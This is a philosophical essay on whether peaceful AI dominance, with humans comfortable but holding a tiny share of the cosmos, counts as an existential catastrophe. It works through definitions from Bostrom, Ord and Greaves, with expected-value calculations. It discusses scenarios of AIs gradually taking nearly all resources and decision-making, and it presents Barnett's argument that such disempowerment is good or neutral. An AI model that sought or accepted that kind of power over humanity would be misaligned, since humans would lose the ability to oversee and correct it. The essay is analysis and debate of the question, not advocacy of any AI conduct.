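# Would peaceful AI dominance be an existential catastrophe if humans stayed safe and comfortable?

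## What counts as an existential catastrophe, and the outcome in dispute

Peaceful AI dominance is a possible long-run outcome in which AI systems hold most resources and make the decisions that shape civilisation, having gained that position through trade, law and delegation instead of force. People disagree most sharply about the version in which humans benefit. In that version, humans are healthy, safe and rich by today's standards, and they raise children, keep their homes and run their towns. AIs own nearly everything else, eventually including other planets and stars, and they decide what happens beyond Earth without asking anybody. No AI broke a law to get there. People hired AIs, invested with them and handed them one decision after another because the AIs decided better, until the human share of resources and power was tiny and had no prospect of growing again.

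Some writers on the long-term future call this outcome an existential catastrophe, which roughly means an event that ends humanity early or destroys most of the value or potential of its future. Others think the outcome is acceptable, or even good. They disagree partly about facts, such as whether the comfort would last, and partly about values. But a fair amount of the disagreement comes from the term itself, which has had several definitions since 2002 that don't all classify this outcome the same way.

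### From extinction to lost potential

The concept comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A later version, from Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, covers either "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or, short of that, the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The word "premature" exempts a civilisation that dies out after it has had its run, since physics will end everything eventually. The word "desirable" makes it explicit that someone has to judge which futures are worth having. (The risk is the chance of the event, and the catastrophe is the event itself, though people often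 use the words interchangeably.)

To explain why existential catastrophes include more than extinction, Bostrom draws on a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit supposed that most people see the biggest difference between peace and the war with survivors. He thought the difference between 99% and 100% was far bigger, because only total extinction cuts off a history that could run for another billion years. If extinction is so much worse than other disasters because of the lost future, then anything else that removes that future belongs in the same class, including events that everyone survives.

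Bostrom's categories include outcomes in which nobody dies. In his 2002 paper, one kind of "crunch" is a stable world order that permanently stops technological progress. His example is Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose citizens are mostly comfortable and content. The 2013 paper has a category that fits peaceful AI dominance more closely, "flawed realization", in which a civilisation reaches technological maturity, meaning something near the maximum feasible productivity and control over nature, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". "Dismally" here means that the outcome allows only a small part of the value that was otherwise attainable, so even a rich and cheerful world can be dismal. "Irremediably" means that nobody can feasibly put it right afterwards.

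However, in the same paper Bostrom places existential risks on a grid of scope and severity, and reserves the label for risks of at least "crushing" severity, which he explains as death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life. People who live better than anyone does today don't seem to have suffered either. He asserts that flawed realization does involve crushing across all future generations, but this is true of the comfortable humans only if their quality of life is measured against what it might have been. The 2002 version has a similar problem. It defines a "terminal" outcome as one that either kills its victims or cripples them so badly that they lose most of their chance at the sort of life they aspire to, and whether that describes a contented human in an AI-run economy depends on what the human aspires to. Two careful readers of the same paper could therefore disagree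 about the disputed outcome, one relying on the grid and the other on the list of categories.

Bostrom also denies that an existential catastrophe must be bad all things considered. Such a catastrophe might, for example, prevent a worse one. Whether peaceful AI dominance meets the definition is therefore a separate question from whether anyone should try to prevent it, though people often argue as if the two were the same.

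The main rival definition came from dissatisfaction with the word "permanent". Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, describe a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of ever escaping. Calling this an existential catastrophe is odd, because the loss is supposed to be permanent and humanity might recover, but excluding it leaves out the kind of event people invented the concept to cover. They conclude that potential can be lost by degrees, and define an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Expected value is the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability.

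Suppose, for illustration, that a flourishing future is worth 100 units, every other future is worth nothing, and the chance of flourishing is 50% before the regime takes power and 5% afterwards. Expected value falls from 50 to 5, so the takeover is an existential catastrophe on the day it happens, whatever comes later. If the remaining chance of escape then disappears, expected value falls from 5 to zero, which is a second catastrophe. If people escape after all, expected value rises sharply, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an "existential eucatastrophe", borrowing Tolkien's word for a sudden turn for the better.

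Whether peaceful AI dominance counts as an existential catastrophe could depend on the definition. Cotton-Barratt and Ord compare the prospects just after an event with those just before it. They read Bostrom as comparing the outcome with the best future still open to humanity, which makes failing to achieve something wonderful a catastrophe in itself. If humans were likely to make poor use of space anyway, a peaceful transfer to AIs might rule out the best possible future but lose little expected value. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, suggests that the two approaches are equivalent on the best reading of "potential".

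Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) gives the shortest definition, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a post comparing definitions by the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes Ord as leaving the threshold vague but insisting that the greater part of that potential is gone and very little remains. By that standard, if humanity kept half of its potential, it would have suffered an enormous loss but not an existential catastrophe.

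Ord says an existential catastrophe need not look catastrophic. If humanity's potential greatly exceeds its present state, simply locking in that state would qualify. He compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child, which severely damages the child's life even though nobody suffers at the time. Convergence Analysis adds that the destruction could in principle happen slowly and unnoticed. This matters for peaceful AI dominance, which has no invasion and no obvious date. Ord dates a delayed catastrophe to the point of no return. In a gradual transfer of wealth and decisions, that would be when humans could no longer take them back, which might be decades before anyone thought to try.

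### Who belongs to "humanity"

All of this depends on whose potential is at stake. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean all Earth-originating intelligent life, and "intelligent" to mean able to develop language, science, technology and cumulative culture. He sees no reason why membership of a biological species should match what people have reason to value. He thinks it could be very good for humans to change themselves so much that they were no longer *Homo sapiens*, and that permanently preventing such change might itself be an existential catastrophe.

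Ord also defines "humanity" broadly, but for a different reason. Humans matter to his definition because they are the only known beings that respond to moral reasons and can set out to do what is best. If humans give rise to new kinds of moral agents, he thinks "humanity" should include them.

Both definitions can include AIs. A society of machines that develops its own science and culture on Earth is Earth-originating intelligent life by Bostrom's criterion, and by Ord's it is part of humanity if its members respond to moral argument. Peaceful AI dominance therefore need not take the stars from humanity in this broad sense, even though AIs would hold almost everything and *Homo sapiens* very little.

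Counting AIs among those whose potential matters does not settle the question, however, because the potential must be for *desirable* development. One of Bostrom's examples of flawed realization is a future in which machine intelligence replaces biological intelligence and the machines have no conscious experience. That civilisation would be wealthy and capable, but arguably no one would be there to enjoy it. Ord similarly worries about people deliberately replacing themselves with machines that cannot feel. So anyone who uses the broad sense still needs to know what the AIs are like and what they do with what they own before drawing a conclusion.

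The broad sense also has an implication that many people find intolerable. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, imagines that the first human mind copied into a computer belongs to a religious extremist. The copy multiplies, and its descendants become vastly more intelligent but keep its convictions. They destroy humanity, then settle the cosmos and live happily. Earth-originating intelligent life has survived and fulfilled its potential, so by the 2002 wording no existential catastrophe has occurred. The narrow sense has the opposite problem. It equates the catastrophe with the end of *Homo sapiens*, so it counts even humans' slow evolution into a wiser and kinder species as a disaster.

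Torres tentatively proposes to define the victims as the present population or any future population that "we care about". This definition gives the intuitive answer in both stories, but it helps much less with peaceful AI dominance, because whether to care about the AIs as heirs is one of the points in dispute. The extremist story is also hard to apply to this case, because it is horrifying mostly for the killing, and here everyone lives and the successors thrive.

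### The size of the cosmic endowment

The claim that humanity could lose nearly all its potential while billions of people live well depends on how large that potential is. The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. It is finite because the accelerating expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away too fast for even light from Earth to reach them.

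Bostrom puts the greatest reachable distance at 4.74 gigaparsecs, or about 15 billion light years. A sphere of that radius has a volume of roughly 450 billion cubic megaparsecs. At one large galaxy per hundred cubic megaparsecs, a common rule of thumb, it holds a little over four billion large galaxies. Counting small galaxies would raise the total, perhaps several times over, while ships that fly well below the speed of light would reach fewer galaxies. Four billion is therefore only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

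Bostrom converts the endowment into lives. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, it offers 10¹⁸ years of human life, or about 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. For the whole reachable universe, he gives a lower bound of 10³⁴ years of biological human life, assuming that one star in a thousand has a planet where a billion people could live for a billion years. If minds can run on computers, the bound rises to 10⁵⁴ years. He grants that several of the inputs are debatable, but argues that the result would still be astronomical if they were off by a few orders of magnitude. That seems right for the comparison with Earth. If humanity kept only the Earth for the full billion years, it would have one part in 10¹⁶ of even the smaller cosmic figure.

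These are estimates of capacity, not of how anyone would use it. Treating them as estimates of loss requires a further premise. For his calculation, Bostrom assumes that the value of lives adds up and that a life counts equally whether or not the person already exists. This is close to the total view, on which an outcome is better the more total welfare it contains. On a person-affecting view, an outcome matters because of how it affects particular people, usually those already alive. Someone who holds this view can accept every number above without seeing a comparable loss.

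Bostrom reckons that a civilisation would need billions of years to reach even 1% of the endowment. Almost all of it would therefore still be untouched when AI dominance became irreversible, but the AIs would have gained control over its eventual use.

### Losing power while keeping a good life

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) distinguishes three things people might mean when they say that AI could disempower humanity.

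- Domination is subjection to illegitimate power. Power over someone is not always illegitimate: a basketball coach decides how the players train and who plays where, but does so with their consent and for their good.
- Incapacitation is the loss of people's capacity to build a flourishing life, which includes getting food and shelter, forming relationships and finding something meaningful to do.
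- Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Disenfranchisement in this sense is a loss of influence by humanity as a whole, and has little to do with voting. Bales counts humanity as having influence even when it is exercised through the whims of a single human dictator, so long as humans play the central role. Most individuals today have almost no say over the course of civilisation, so an ordinary person might live through the loss without feeling any change.

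Bales describes something very close to the disputed outcome. Humanity keeps most of the Earth's resources and maintains a flourishing society, while AIs take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. He suggests that AIs might leave the Earth alone because they have some minimal concern for human welfare, or because human weapons make the planet more trouble than it is worth. People in this scenario are disenfranchised, because they have no part in the largest decisions, but they are not incapacitated, because they can still make good lives. Whether they are also dominated depends on whether the AIs' power over them is legitimate. On the view of freedom that Bales takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, illegitimate power dominates people even if it is never used.

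His main subject is AIs that seize power, so not all of his arguments apply to AIs that acquire it by trade. He grants that trading AIs could gain a hold over humans through economic pressure, much as critics accuse powerful states and lenders of doing today. But he thinks the argument that humans would be disempowered is more complicated in that case, because its proponents must explain why an exchange that both sides wanted would leave one of them powerless.

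Bales does not conclude that the outcome would be bad. He is unsure whether to call it disempowerment, since humans could still create a flourishing civilisation, and he suspects that people will find the word apt roughly to the extent that they dislike the result. He allows that once many AIs with moral status exist, it might be just for them to have most of the say. But he adds that it does not follow that people should be glad of this beforehand, when they can still choose whether to create such AIs. Someone can consistently believe that the AIs wrong nobody by keeping their power and that humanity made a terrible mistake by letting them gain it.

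A broader term, permanent disempowerment, covers any lasting condition in which humanity cannot determine its own future. Extinction is the most extreme case. Short of extinction, the usual comparison is with chimpanzees, whose survival and living conditions depend on human plans they cannot influence. This is as true of a chimpanzee in a well-run sanctuary as of one in a shrinking forest, so a group can live well and still be disempowered. Humans who really do govern the Earth would be disempowered if "its own future" includes what they and their descendants might have done in space, but not if it means only life on Earth. A century of AI management that humans could end whenever they liked would not qualify, because it would not be permanent.

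One view is that peaceful AI dominance is an existential catastrophe, however pleasant life on Earth becomes, because humanity permanently loses the chance to do nearly everything it could have done with its future. The other view is that the outcome is acceptable, and perhaps good, because people live well, nobody forced them into it, and they don't lose anything by missing out on galaxies they never had.

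## A comfortable humanity with one galaxy in four billion

We can most easily judge whether people lose anything by missing out on distant galaxies if we consider a case where everything else goes well for them. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, describes such a case in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025). He supposes that AI companies carry on as they are and soon build artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AIs that can develop technology without limit and without essential human help. He thinks these AIs will probably care about humans slightly, enough for humanity to survive and live well, but only on a "tiny little bit" of the cosmic endowment. Humans would then avoid extinction but miss out on a golden age.

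He doesn't say how tiny. For illustration, suppose that humans get one galaxy. Nesov puts the number of reachable galaxies at about four billion, as Bostrom does, so humans would hold 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the total. (The Earth catches a similar fraction of the Sun's light, 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth…*, and he doubts that AIs would spare humans even that.)

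Nesov allows that AIs might win the other galaxies in a conflict, or that people might hand them over. Only the handover would be peaceful AI dominance, but his points about resources apply in both cases.

### Why a tiny allotment could still give people good lives

Nesov argues that people mostly drive species towards extinction when preserving them is difficult, because the harm is hard to track, people struggle to coordinate, and the animals sometimes do damage of their own. Farmed animals suffer because the process that hurts them produces something people want. He thinks neither reason would apply to humans under superintelligent AIs, meaning AIs far more capable than any person. Such AIs would have no use for humans, so they would run no process that made people suffer as a by-product. Once their advantage was large enough, keeping humans alive and harmless would take almost none of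 their resources.

Nesov then considers what would limit the quality of the lives that AIs provided. A government that wants better hospitals today runs short of doctors, equipment and knowledge, but AIs with mature technology would have plenty of all three. In the long run, he argues, only the supply of matter, the speed of light and the expansion of the universe would constrain them. The machinery for looking after humans superbly would take up a fraction of the matter in the galaxy already set aside for humans, so the AIs would gain almost nothing by running that galaxy badly. He therefore sees no reason why they wouldn't run it as well as anyone could in principle, which includes leaving people with enough problems of their own to make life interesting.

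In replies to readers, Nesov explains why he expects disempowerment to be the only ill that remains in a future where quality of life is otherwise unrestricted. Curing diseases or ending poverty takes knowledge and modest amounts of matter, but letting humans become the AIs' equals would take stars, which the AIs have other uses for.

All of this assumes that AIs care about humans even a little. Nesov thinks that training on human writing, together with partly successful efforts to give AIs good values, might leave them with about as much regard for humanity as humans would have for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. People probably wouldn't mistreat the octopuses or let them die out if protecting them were safe and took almost no resources. Nesov grants that his argument fails without this minimal regard, however few resources protection would take, and whether AIs would spare humans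 is a separate problem.

One reader of the post called the balance very fragile, because slightly less regard for humans would mean extinction and slightly more would mean real power-sharing. But if keeping humans comfortable takes as few resources as Nesov thinks, the range between those outcomes is wide. Whether AIs devoted a billionth of their resources to humans or a thousandth, humanity would be comfortable but have very little. The reader would be right only if AIs tended to have either no regard for humans or a lot, which is possible.

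Another reader asked why intelligent beings should want ever more, when so many human traditions recommend restraint. Someone replied that AIs without restraint would outgrow the others, unless the AIs coordinated to prevent it. A third participant doubted this because the heads of the largest companies are generally less ruthless than warlords. Still, Nesov's outcome requires only that some AIs want to expand and that nobody stops them.

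I find a gap elsewhere more troubling for the claim about comfort: AIs might want humanity to continue without caring how people live.

AIs could want to preserve humans without caring what humans want, just as people preserve historic buildings, which have no wishes. Nesov's point that helping humans flourish would take few resources explains why it would be easy for AIs that wanted to do it, but not why they would want to. The octopus comparison therefore has to give reason to expect both that AIs would want to keep humans alive and that they would want to treat them well.

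### What the humans would still lose

Nesov measures the loss against what he calls the future of humanity, which is everything that develops out of present human civilisation. In the distant future it might contain few biological humans or none, and many of its members might never have been human. It could include AIs, but only if the rest of that civilisation, on reflection, endorsed them as a good part of its future. The AIs that take the other galaxies don't count if they are alien enough. His definition is broader than *Homo sapiens* but narrower than Bostrom's "Earth-originating intelligent life".

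Nesov's definition also has a consequence that many people would reject. He notes that very stingy AIs could let everyone die and recreate humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. He says this would kill the people now alive but preserve the future of humanity. Nobody dies in the comfortable case, so people now alive would not have this reason to object, but the example shows how little his definition depends on particular people.

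He assumes that if humanity has a long future at all, it will live under superintelligent governance, even if people succeed completely in giving AIs the right values, so he doesn't treat human rule as what's at stake either. The good outcome and the disempowered one differ in how many resources the future of humanity gets. Those resources might not even be a separate region of space, since humanity could run as computation spread through the AIs' territory, with a fixed share of the total and no direct access to the physical world.

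Even in comfort, people with a small share of the universe would have less room to grow. A person with enough time and help might want to become a far more powerful mind, perhaps as powerful as the AIs in charge. But a given amount of matter can do only so much computation, and only so much matter fits around one star. If a mind spread over several stars, signals would take years to pass between its parts.

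Humans would also have less time. Long after the last stars burn out, civilisations will have to live on whatever resources remain, and even those will dwindle, because black holes will evaporate and protons might decay. With a smaller stock, a civilisation of a given size would have to shrink or end sooner.

How much the living would lose in these ways depends on the absolute size of humanity's share. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so if humans kept it and divided it equally among the eight billion people alive today, each would have at least twelve, more than enough to become a star-sized mind. If humans kept only the Solar System, almost nobody could become one. Someone who mainly cares about what present people could become should therefore much prefer keeping the galaxy, even though both shares are minute fractions of the cosmic endowment and would look almost the same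 to someone counting galaxies.

A common reply is that humans could have a small share and still be better off than they would have been without AIs. Carl Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise of this kind, described in *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*. Digital minds would produce far more than humans could alone, so they could take the vast majority of the resources and still leave humans richer. This is persuasive for goods that wouldn't exist without the AIs, but less so for galaxies, which already exist.

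Nesov argues that the AIs wouldn't win more galaxies from alien civilisations either. Any expanding civilisation with superintelligence would probably reach the limits of technology long before it met another, so neither would have a technical advantage. Future humans could therefore have had most of what the AIs keep for themselves, except the few galaxies that would become unreachable if humans waited.

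Bostrom's 2013 paper divides existential risks into four classes:

- Human extinction, which happens before humanity reaches technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches maturity.
- Flawed realization, in which it reaches maturity in a dismally and irremediably flawed way.
- Subsequent ruination, in which it reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them.

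Nesov's case fits flawed realization best, because technology matures, nobody can undo the division of resources, and humans get only a tiny fraction of what they might have had. It would be subsequent ruination if people reached technological maturity in full control and then gave the galaxies away. One could even argue that it is permanent stagnation, since humans never control nature themselves if the AIs don't count as part of humanity. But flawed realization requires the outcome to be dismal compared with what was attainable, and whether it is depends on how one measures the loss.

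### Greaves's test for a catastrophe

Greaves examines several meanings of "potential" to find one that makes the loss measurable. The simplest defines humanity's potential as the best future still possible. On that reading, potential can fall but never rise, and an existential catastrophe is an event that makes the best remaining future drastically worse. Peaceful AI dominance looks like an obvious example, because humanity seems to have lost the chance to flourish across four billion galaxies.

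However, hardly anything becomes strictly impossible. Greaves points out that even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity exactly. Taken literally, this reading implies that extinction doesn't reduce humanity's potential. One could count only realistic possibilities, but whether a possibility is realistic depends on its probability, which already suggests a measure that uses probabilities throughout.

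Her other objection, which doesn't need exotic physics, uses "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", her version of the totalitarian takeover that Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe. In it, people have about a 1% chance of overthrowing the regime. The best possible future is still possible, so on this reading humanity has kept all of its potential. Greaves thinks the small chance of escape is welcome, but that the takeover is still an existential catastrophe.

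The same problem arises with AIs. Suppose that humans living comfortably in their one galaxy had a 1% chance of someday persuading the AIs to give them all the other galaxies. Anyone who thought the original outcome a catastrophe would surely call this one a catastrophe too, even though the best possible future could still happen.

Greaves also considers measuring potential by how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could. She rejects this because many catastrophes are worrying precisely when nobody expects humanity to act well. For example, if people are likely to hand control to AIs gradually, through a long series of shortsighted decisions, a measure that assumes they will act as well as they could ignores that danger.

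That leaves expected value, which gives the 1% chance of escape exactly 1% of the weight. Greaves turns this into an inequality. In simplified notation, an event is an existential catastrophe if

E(before) − E(after) > α × [E(before) − E(extinction)].

E(before) is the expected value of the future on the evidence available before the event, and E(after) is the expected value if the event happens. E(extinction) is the value of a world in which humanity dies out immediately and painlessly. The bracket on the right is therefore what humanity's survival is worth, and α is the fraction of it that an event must destroy to count as an existential catastrophe. If survival is worth 100 units and an event destroys 60 of them, the event is a catastrophe when α is 50% but not when α is 90%. Greaves suggests 90% but says 50% would also be reasonable. She thinks some vagueness here is desirable because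 the ordinary concept is just as vague. Her preferred definition also requires the loss to be permanent.

Applying the inequality requires separating what an event causes from what it reveals. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that is secretly impossible to overthrow. When people discover this, their hopes collapse, but the discovery didn't cause the disaster. She therefore calculates E(after) by asking what would happen if the event occurred, holding fixed the things it doesn't cause. Similarly, if researchers announced one day that humans could no longer take back control from AIs, the announcement would be terrible news but would itself destroy very little, because the catastrophe would already have happened.

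### How much value one galaxy preserves

To isolate the effect of humanity's smaller share, suppose for now that humanity would otherwise have been certain to keep the whole endowment and use it well, and that nothing AIs do with their galaxies has any value. If extinction has a value of zero and the full endowment a value of one, the loss is one minus the value of humanity having a single galaxy.

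If value is linear in resources, twice as many galaxies are worth twice as much. Humanity would then keep 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the value with one galaxy and lose the other 99.999999975%, which is almost as much as it would lose by going extinct. That loss would count as an existential catastrophe for any plausible α, even if humans stayed comfortable.

But value might level off as humans hold more galaxies. A simple formula for this is x/(x + k), where x is the number of galaxies they hold and k is the number that gives half of the greatest possible value. If k = 1, one galaxy gives 1/(1 + 1), so humans lose half of that value. If k = 0.01, one galaxy gives 1/1.01, so they lose only about 1%, and the other four billion galaxies would hardly improve the future.

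Diminishing returns alone don't make one galaxy nearly as valuable as four billion. Suppose that value grows as the logarithm of (1 + x), where x is the number of galaxies humans have. Going from one billion galaxies to two billion then adds about as much value as the first galaxy did. It takes about 32 steps of that size to get from nothing to four billion galaxies, so one galaxy provides only about 1/32 of the total value.

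| How value depends on the number of galaxies, x | Value that one galaxy preserves | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to x | 0.000000025% | Nearly 100% |
| Logarithm of (1 + x) | About 3% | About 97% |
| x/(x + 1) | 50% | 50% |
| x/(x + 0.01) | About 99% | About 1% |

Value also has to level off within the share that humans get. If they kept only the Solar System, they would have about one hundred-billionth of a galaxy. Even at k = 0.01, that would preserve only about a billionth of the value, because reaching half of the maximum would take a billion stars. To be content with one star, a person must think that a single magnificent solar system already achieves most of what any civilisation could, and many people may well think so.

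Forethought's *Is eutopia the default outcome*, a post by a research group studying AI's long-term effects, distinguishes "easygoing" views, on which a near-best future is fairly easy to reach, from "fussy" views, on which it is hard. It gives risk-neutral total utilitarianism as an example of an unbounded view, since enough happy people can produce any amount of value. The post considers views on which value grows faster than resources very implausible, and views with diminishing returns more plausible if they have an upper limit. That leaves something like the linear and levelling-off valuations as the main candidates, and they give opposite verdicts on Nesov's case.

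Each valuation has a serious problem. Suppose someone could choose between one flourishing galaxy for certain and a gamble with a 1% chance of two hundred flourishing galaxies and a 99% chance of extinction. A linear valuation favours the gamble, because its expected value is two galaxies, but most people would find taking it reckless. If x flourishing galaxies are instead worth x/(x + 1), the certain galaxy is worth 0.5 and the gamble about 0.01, which matches that reaction. But the same formula implies that if humanity already had a million galaxies, losing half of them with everyone in them would barely matter. Someone who rejects the gamble as reckless should find that implication at least as disturbing.

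*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) uses a simpler definition of "existential catastrophe", a future of near-zero value. Whether a future with one galaxy meets this definition also depends on the shape of the curve. It would meet it on the linear valuation but be far from meeting it at k = 0.01. At k = 1, the outcome would be an enormous loss but not an existential catastrophe.

*Beyond Existential Risk* explains why such middling outcomes matter for deciding what to work on. Focusing only on existential risk would make sense if likely futures were either extremely good or comparatively worthless. That might be the case if value had an upper limit, because most futures that avoided disaster might then come close to it. *Beyond Existential Risk* finds this and other reasons inadequate. A comfortable humanity with half of the attainable value would clearly fall between the two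 extremes, and improving that future might matter as much as preventing a catastrophe.

### What people expected beforehand

The calculations so far assume that humanity would certainly keep the endowment and use it well. We can't justify that assumption, and dropping it can reverse the verdict. Suppose a human-run future is worth 1, a comfortable AI-run future 0.1 and extinction 0. The 0.1 is only an example, and for now we set the chance of extinction to zero.

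Suppose human rule had a 90% chance and comfortable AI rule the other 10%. The expected value beforehand is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.91. If AI rule comes about, expected value falls to 0.1, a loss of 89%. Now suppose human rule had only a 5% chance. The expected value beforehand is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 0.145, and the fall to 0.1 is a loss of 31%. With α at 50%, the AI-run future is an existential catastrophe only in the first case, even though people's lives in it are the same in both.

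| Chance of human rule beforehand | Expected value beforehand | Loss if AIs run the future | Gain if humans run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.91 | 89% | 10% |
| 50% | 0.55 | 82% | 82% |
| 5% | 0.145 | 31% | 590% |

With α at 50%, the dividing line is a prior chance of human rule of about 11%, where the expected value is 0.2 and the AI-run future loses exactly half of it. With α at 90%, there is no dividing line, because an outcome worth 0.1 can never lose more than 90% of the expected value, even if human rule had been certain. Greaves's two suggestions for α therefore disagree about every case in which human rule had a better than 11% chance.

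Including a chance of extinction changes the result again. If the chance of human rule stays at 5%, with a 45% chance of comfortable AI rule and a 50% chance of extinction, the expected value beforehand is 0.095. The AI-run future is then slightly better than what people had reason to expect.

This is awkward for anyone who considers permanent disempowerment both the default outcome and an existential catastrophe. Dung expects it by 2100 in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, although he counts extinction as a form of disempowerment. Nesov said he expected his scenario by default. He suggested perhaps a 2% chance that humanity would get a significant part of the endowment, a 20% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of outcomes that warp humanity's future against its wishes. That leaves about 77% for comfortable disempowerment.

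If disempowerment is worth 0.1 and the bad outcomes are worth nothing, Nesov's odds give an expected value of 0.02 + 0.077, or 0.097. Comfortable disempowerment would then be worth slightly more than the expected value. It would destroy more than half of the expected value only if it were worth less than about 1.6% of a future in which humanity did well.

Nesov can still consistently call the outcome a catastrophe if he values resources linearly and gives no value to what AIs do with them. One galaxy is then worth far less than a 2% chance of the full endowment. Even with a one-in-a-billion chance, and one galaxy otherwise, the expected value beforehand would be about 1.25 × 10⁻⁹ of the full endowment, and ending up with one galaxy would lose 80% of that. Low expectations are a reason not to call the outcome a catastrophe only for people who think it preserves a substantial part of what humanity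 could have achieved.

Another way to keep the word is to place the catastrophe earlier. Greaves discusses a version of her definition that compares expected value at two times using objective chances, meaning the real odds of different futures whether or not anyone knows them. Suppose that human rule really had a 90% chance at one time and only a 5% chance thirty years later. With the values above, humanity lost 84% of its expected value during those thirty years, perhaps while human governments were still making all the decisions. The final transfer of power then removed 31% of what was left. A person who thinks disempowerment is now the default could say that the catastrophe has largely happened already, but only if the odds actually fell. If human control was never likely, people who learn this have corrected a mistake, not suffered a catastrophe.

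Comparing expected value at two dates also works for a gradual process. If expected value falls from 0.91 to 0.1 in a hundred equal proportional steps, each step destroys only about 2% of what remained. The whole series would be an existential catastrophe, but no single contract, appointment or delegation would be one, even with α at 50%.

A large enough gain in the right-hand column of the table is an existential eucatastrophe. Greaves requires a rise in expected value at least comparable to the future's previous expected value. If human rule had a 5% chance, securing it multiplies expected value almost sevenfold, which clearly qualifies. If it had a 90% chance, securing it adds only 10%, because human rule was already likely. At 50%, losing human rule is a catastrophe and securing it is a eucatastrophe.

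Someone who thinks disempowerment is nearly inevitable should therefore describe humanity as hoping for a eucatastrophe more than facing a catastrophe, at least if comfortable disempowerment has substantial value. Both descriptions favour making human control more likely, so the practical advice may be the same, but they suggest different attitudes to failure. Cotton-Barratt and Ord give the origin of life as a probable past eucatastrophe, and think it more natural to say that a barren planet missed one than that it suffered a catastrophe lasting billions of years.

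Comfortable AI rule could be a eucatastrophe if extinction had been likely enough. Suppose the odds beforehand were 2% for human rule, 10% for comfortable AI rule and 88% for extinction, and that these outcomes are worth 1, 0.1 and 0. The expected value would be 0.03. Ending up with comfortable AI rule would more than triple it, even though humanity would have lost nearly all of the cosmic endowment.

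### The quantities that decide the case

If extinction has a value of zero, then under Greaves's inequality the outcome is an existential catastrophe if its value is less than (1 − α) times the expected value beforehand. At α = 50%, for example, it is a catastrophe if it is worth less than half of what people had reason to expect.

The outcome's value depends on humanity's share, the shape of the value function, and the worth of what AIs do with the rest. Quite different combinations of these could produce the figure of 0.1. If value levels off with k = 9 and what AIs do with the rest is worth nothing, humanity's one galaxy is worth 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. If value is linear, that galaxy adds practically nothing, and the outcome is worth 0.1 only if AIs use their galaxies a tenth as well as humans would have.

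If value grows in proportion to resources, giving humans a thousand galaxies instead of one would therefore make almost no difference to whether the outcome is an existential catastrophe. That would depend on how valuable the AIs' use of resources is, what humans would have achieved with them, and how likely humans were to get the chance. If value levels off early, the human share matters a great deal up to a point, and a single galaxy may be more than enough to reach that point.

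## Well-off retirees in an economy owned by AIs

Many people would judge the outcome by how humans live, regardless of what fraction of the universe they hold. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, is one of them. In the future he thinks most likely, AIs gain legal rights, earn more than humans at almost all work and end up with over 99% of the world's income. Humans become economically obsolete but not poor, because the economy grows so much that even a tiny share of it makes them rich by today's standards.

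Barnett compares humans' situation to retirement. Retired people still trade, but they mostly pay with savings and benefits instead of wages. He expects humans to live on interest, dividends, sales of assets, government benefits, and gifts from relatives and charities. Some would keep jobs in which customers prefer a human, possibly including childcare. Others would copy their minds onto computers and join the AIs. Whether the retirees' income would stay secure is a separate problem, so we assume for now that it would.

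The economist Robin Hanson described a similar retirement earlier, in *The Age of Em*. In his scenario, copies of human minds running on computers do nearly all the work, and ordinary humans live on the capital they own. Hanson's economy is easier to see as a continuation of humanity than Barnett's, because its workers remember being human, while Barnett's AIs might have goals that no human ever had.

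### Peaceful and violent disempowerment

Barnett agrees that humans lose power in this future, but he judges peaceful disempowerment differently from violent disempowerment, in which AIs take power by force. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (2025), he describes the peaceful kind as a decline in humanity's relative wealth, prestige and authority that happens without major violence and leaves humans and AIs cooperating to their mutual benefit. He considers the violent kind morally bad and the peaceful kind probably good, or at worst neutral.

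He sets a fairly demanding standard for "peaceful". AIs would fail it if they heated the atmosphere until humans died, stole humanity's wealth and left people destitute, or subverted law and politics so completely that humans lost all their rights.

Barnett relies on this distinction when he criticizes Dung's argument that AI will disempower humanity by 2100. He says Dung's definition of disempowerment covers both a future in which humans get less than 1% of income but live very well and one in which AIs keep them poor and oppressed forever. An argument that some kind of disempowerment is likely can therefore lead readers to believe that oppression is likely. Dung replied that he mainly meant extinction or perpetual oppression and granted that he could have been clearer, though he also considers comfortable disempowerment significant. He thinks the ambiguity could affect only his premise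 that AIs will try to disempower humans, since someone who expects AIs to compromise should think comfort much more likely than oppression.

Barnett's position combines three claims, and a person could accept any of them without the others:

- How well people live in absolute terms matters, and humanity's share of wealth does not.
- A lawful and voluntary transfer of power makes the result acceptable.
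- The interests of people who already exist outweigh those of people who might exist later.

### Growing richer while owning less

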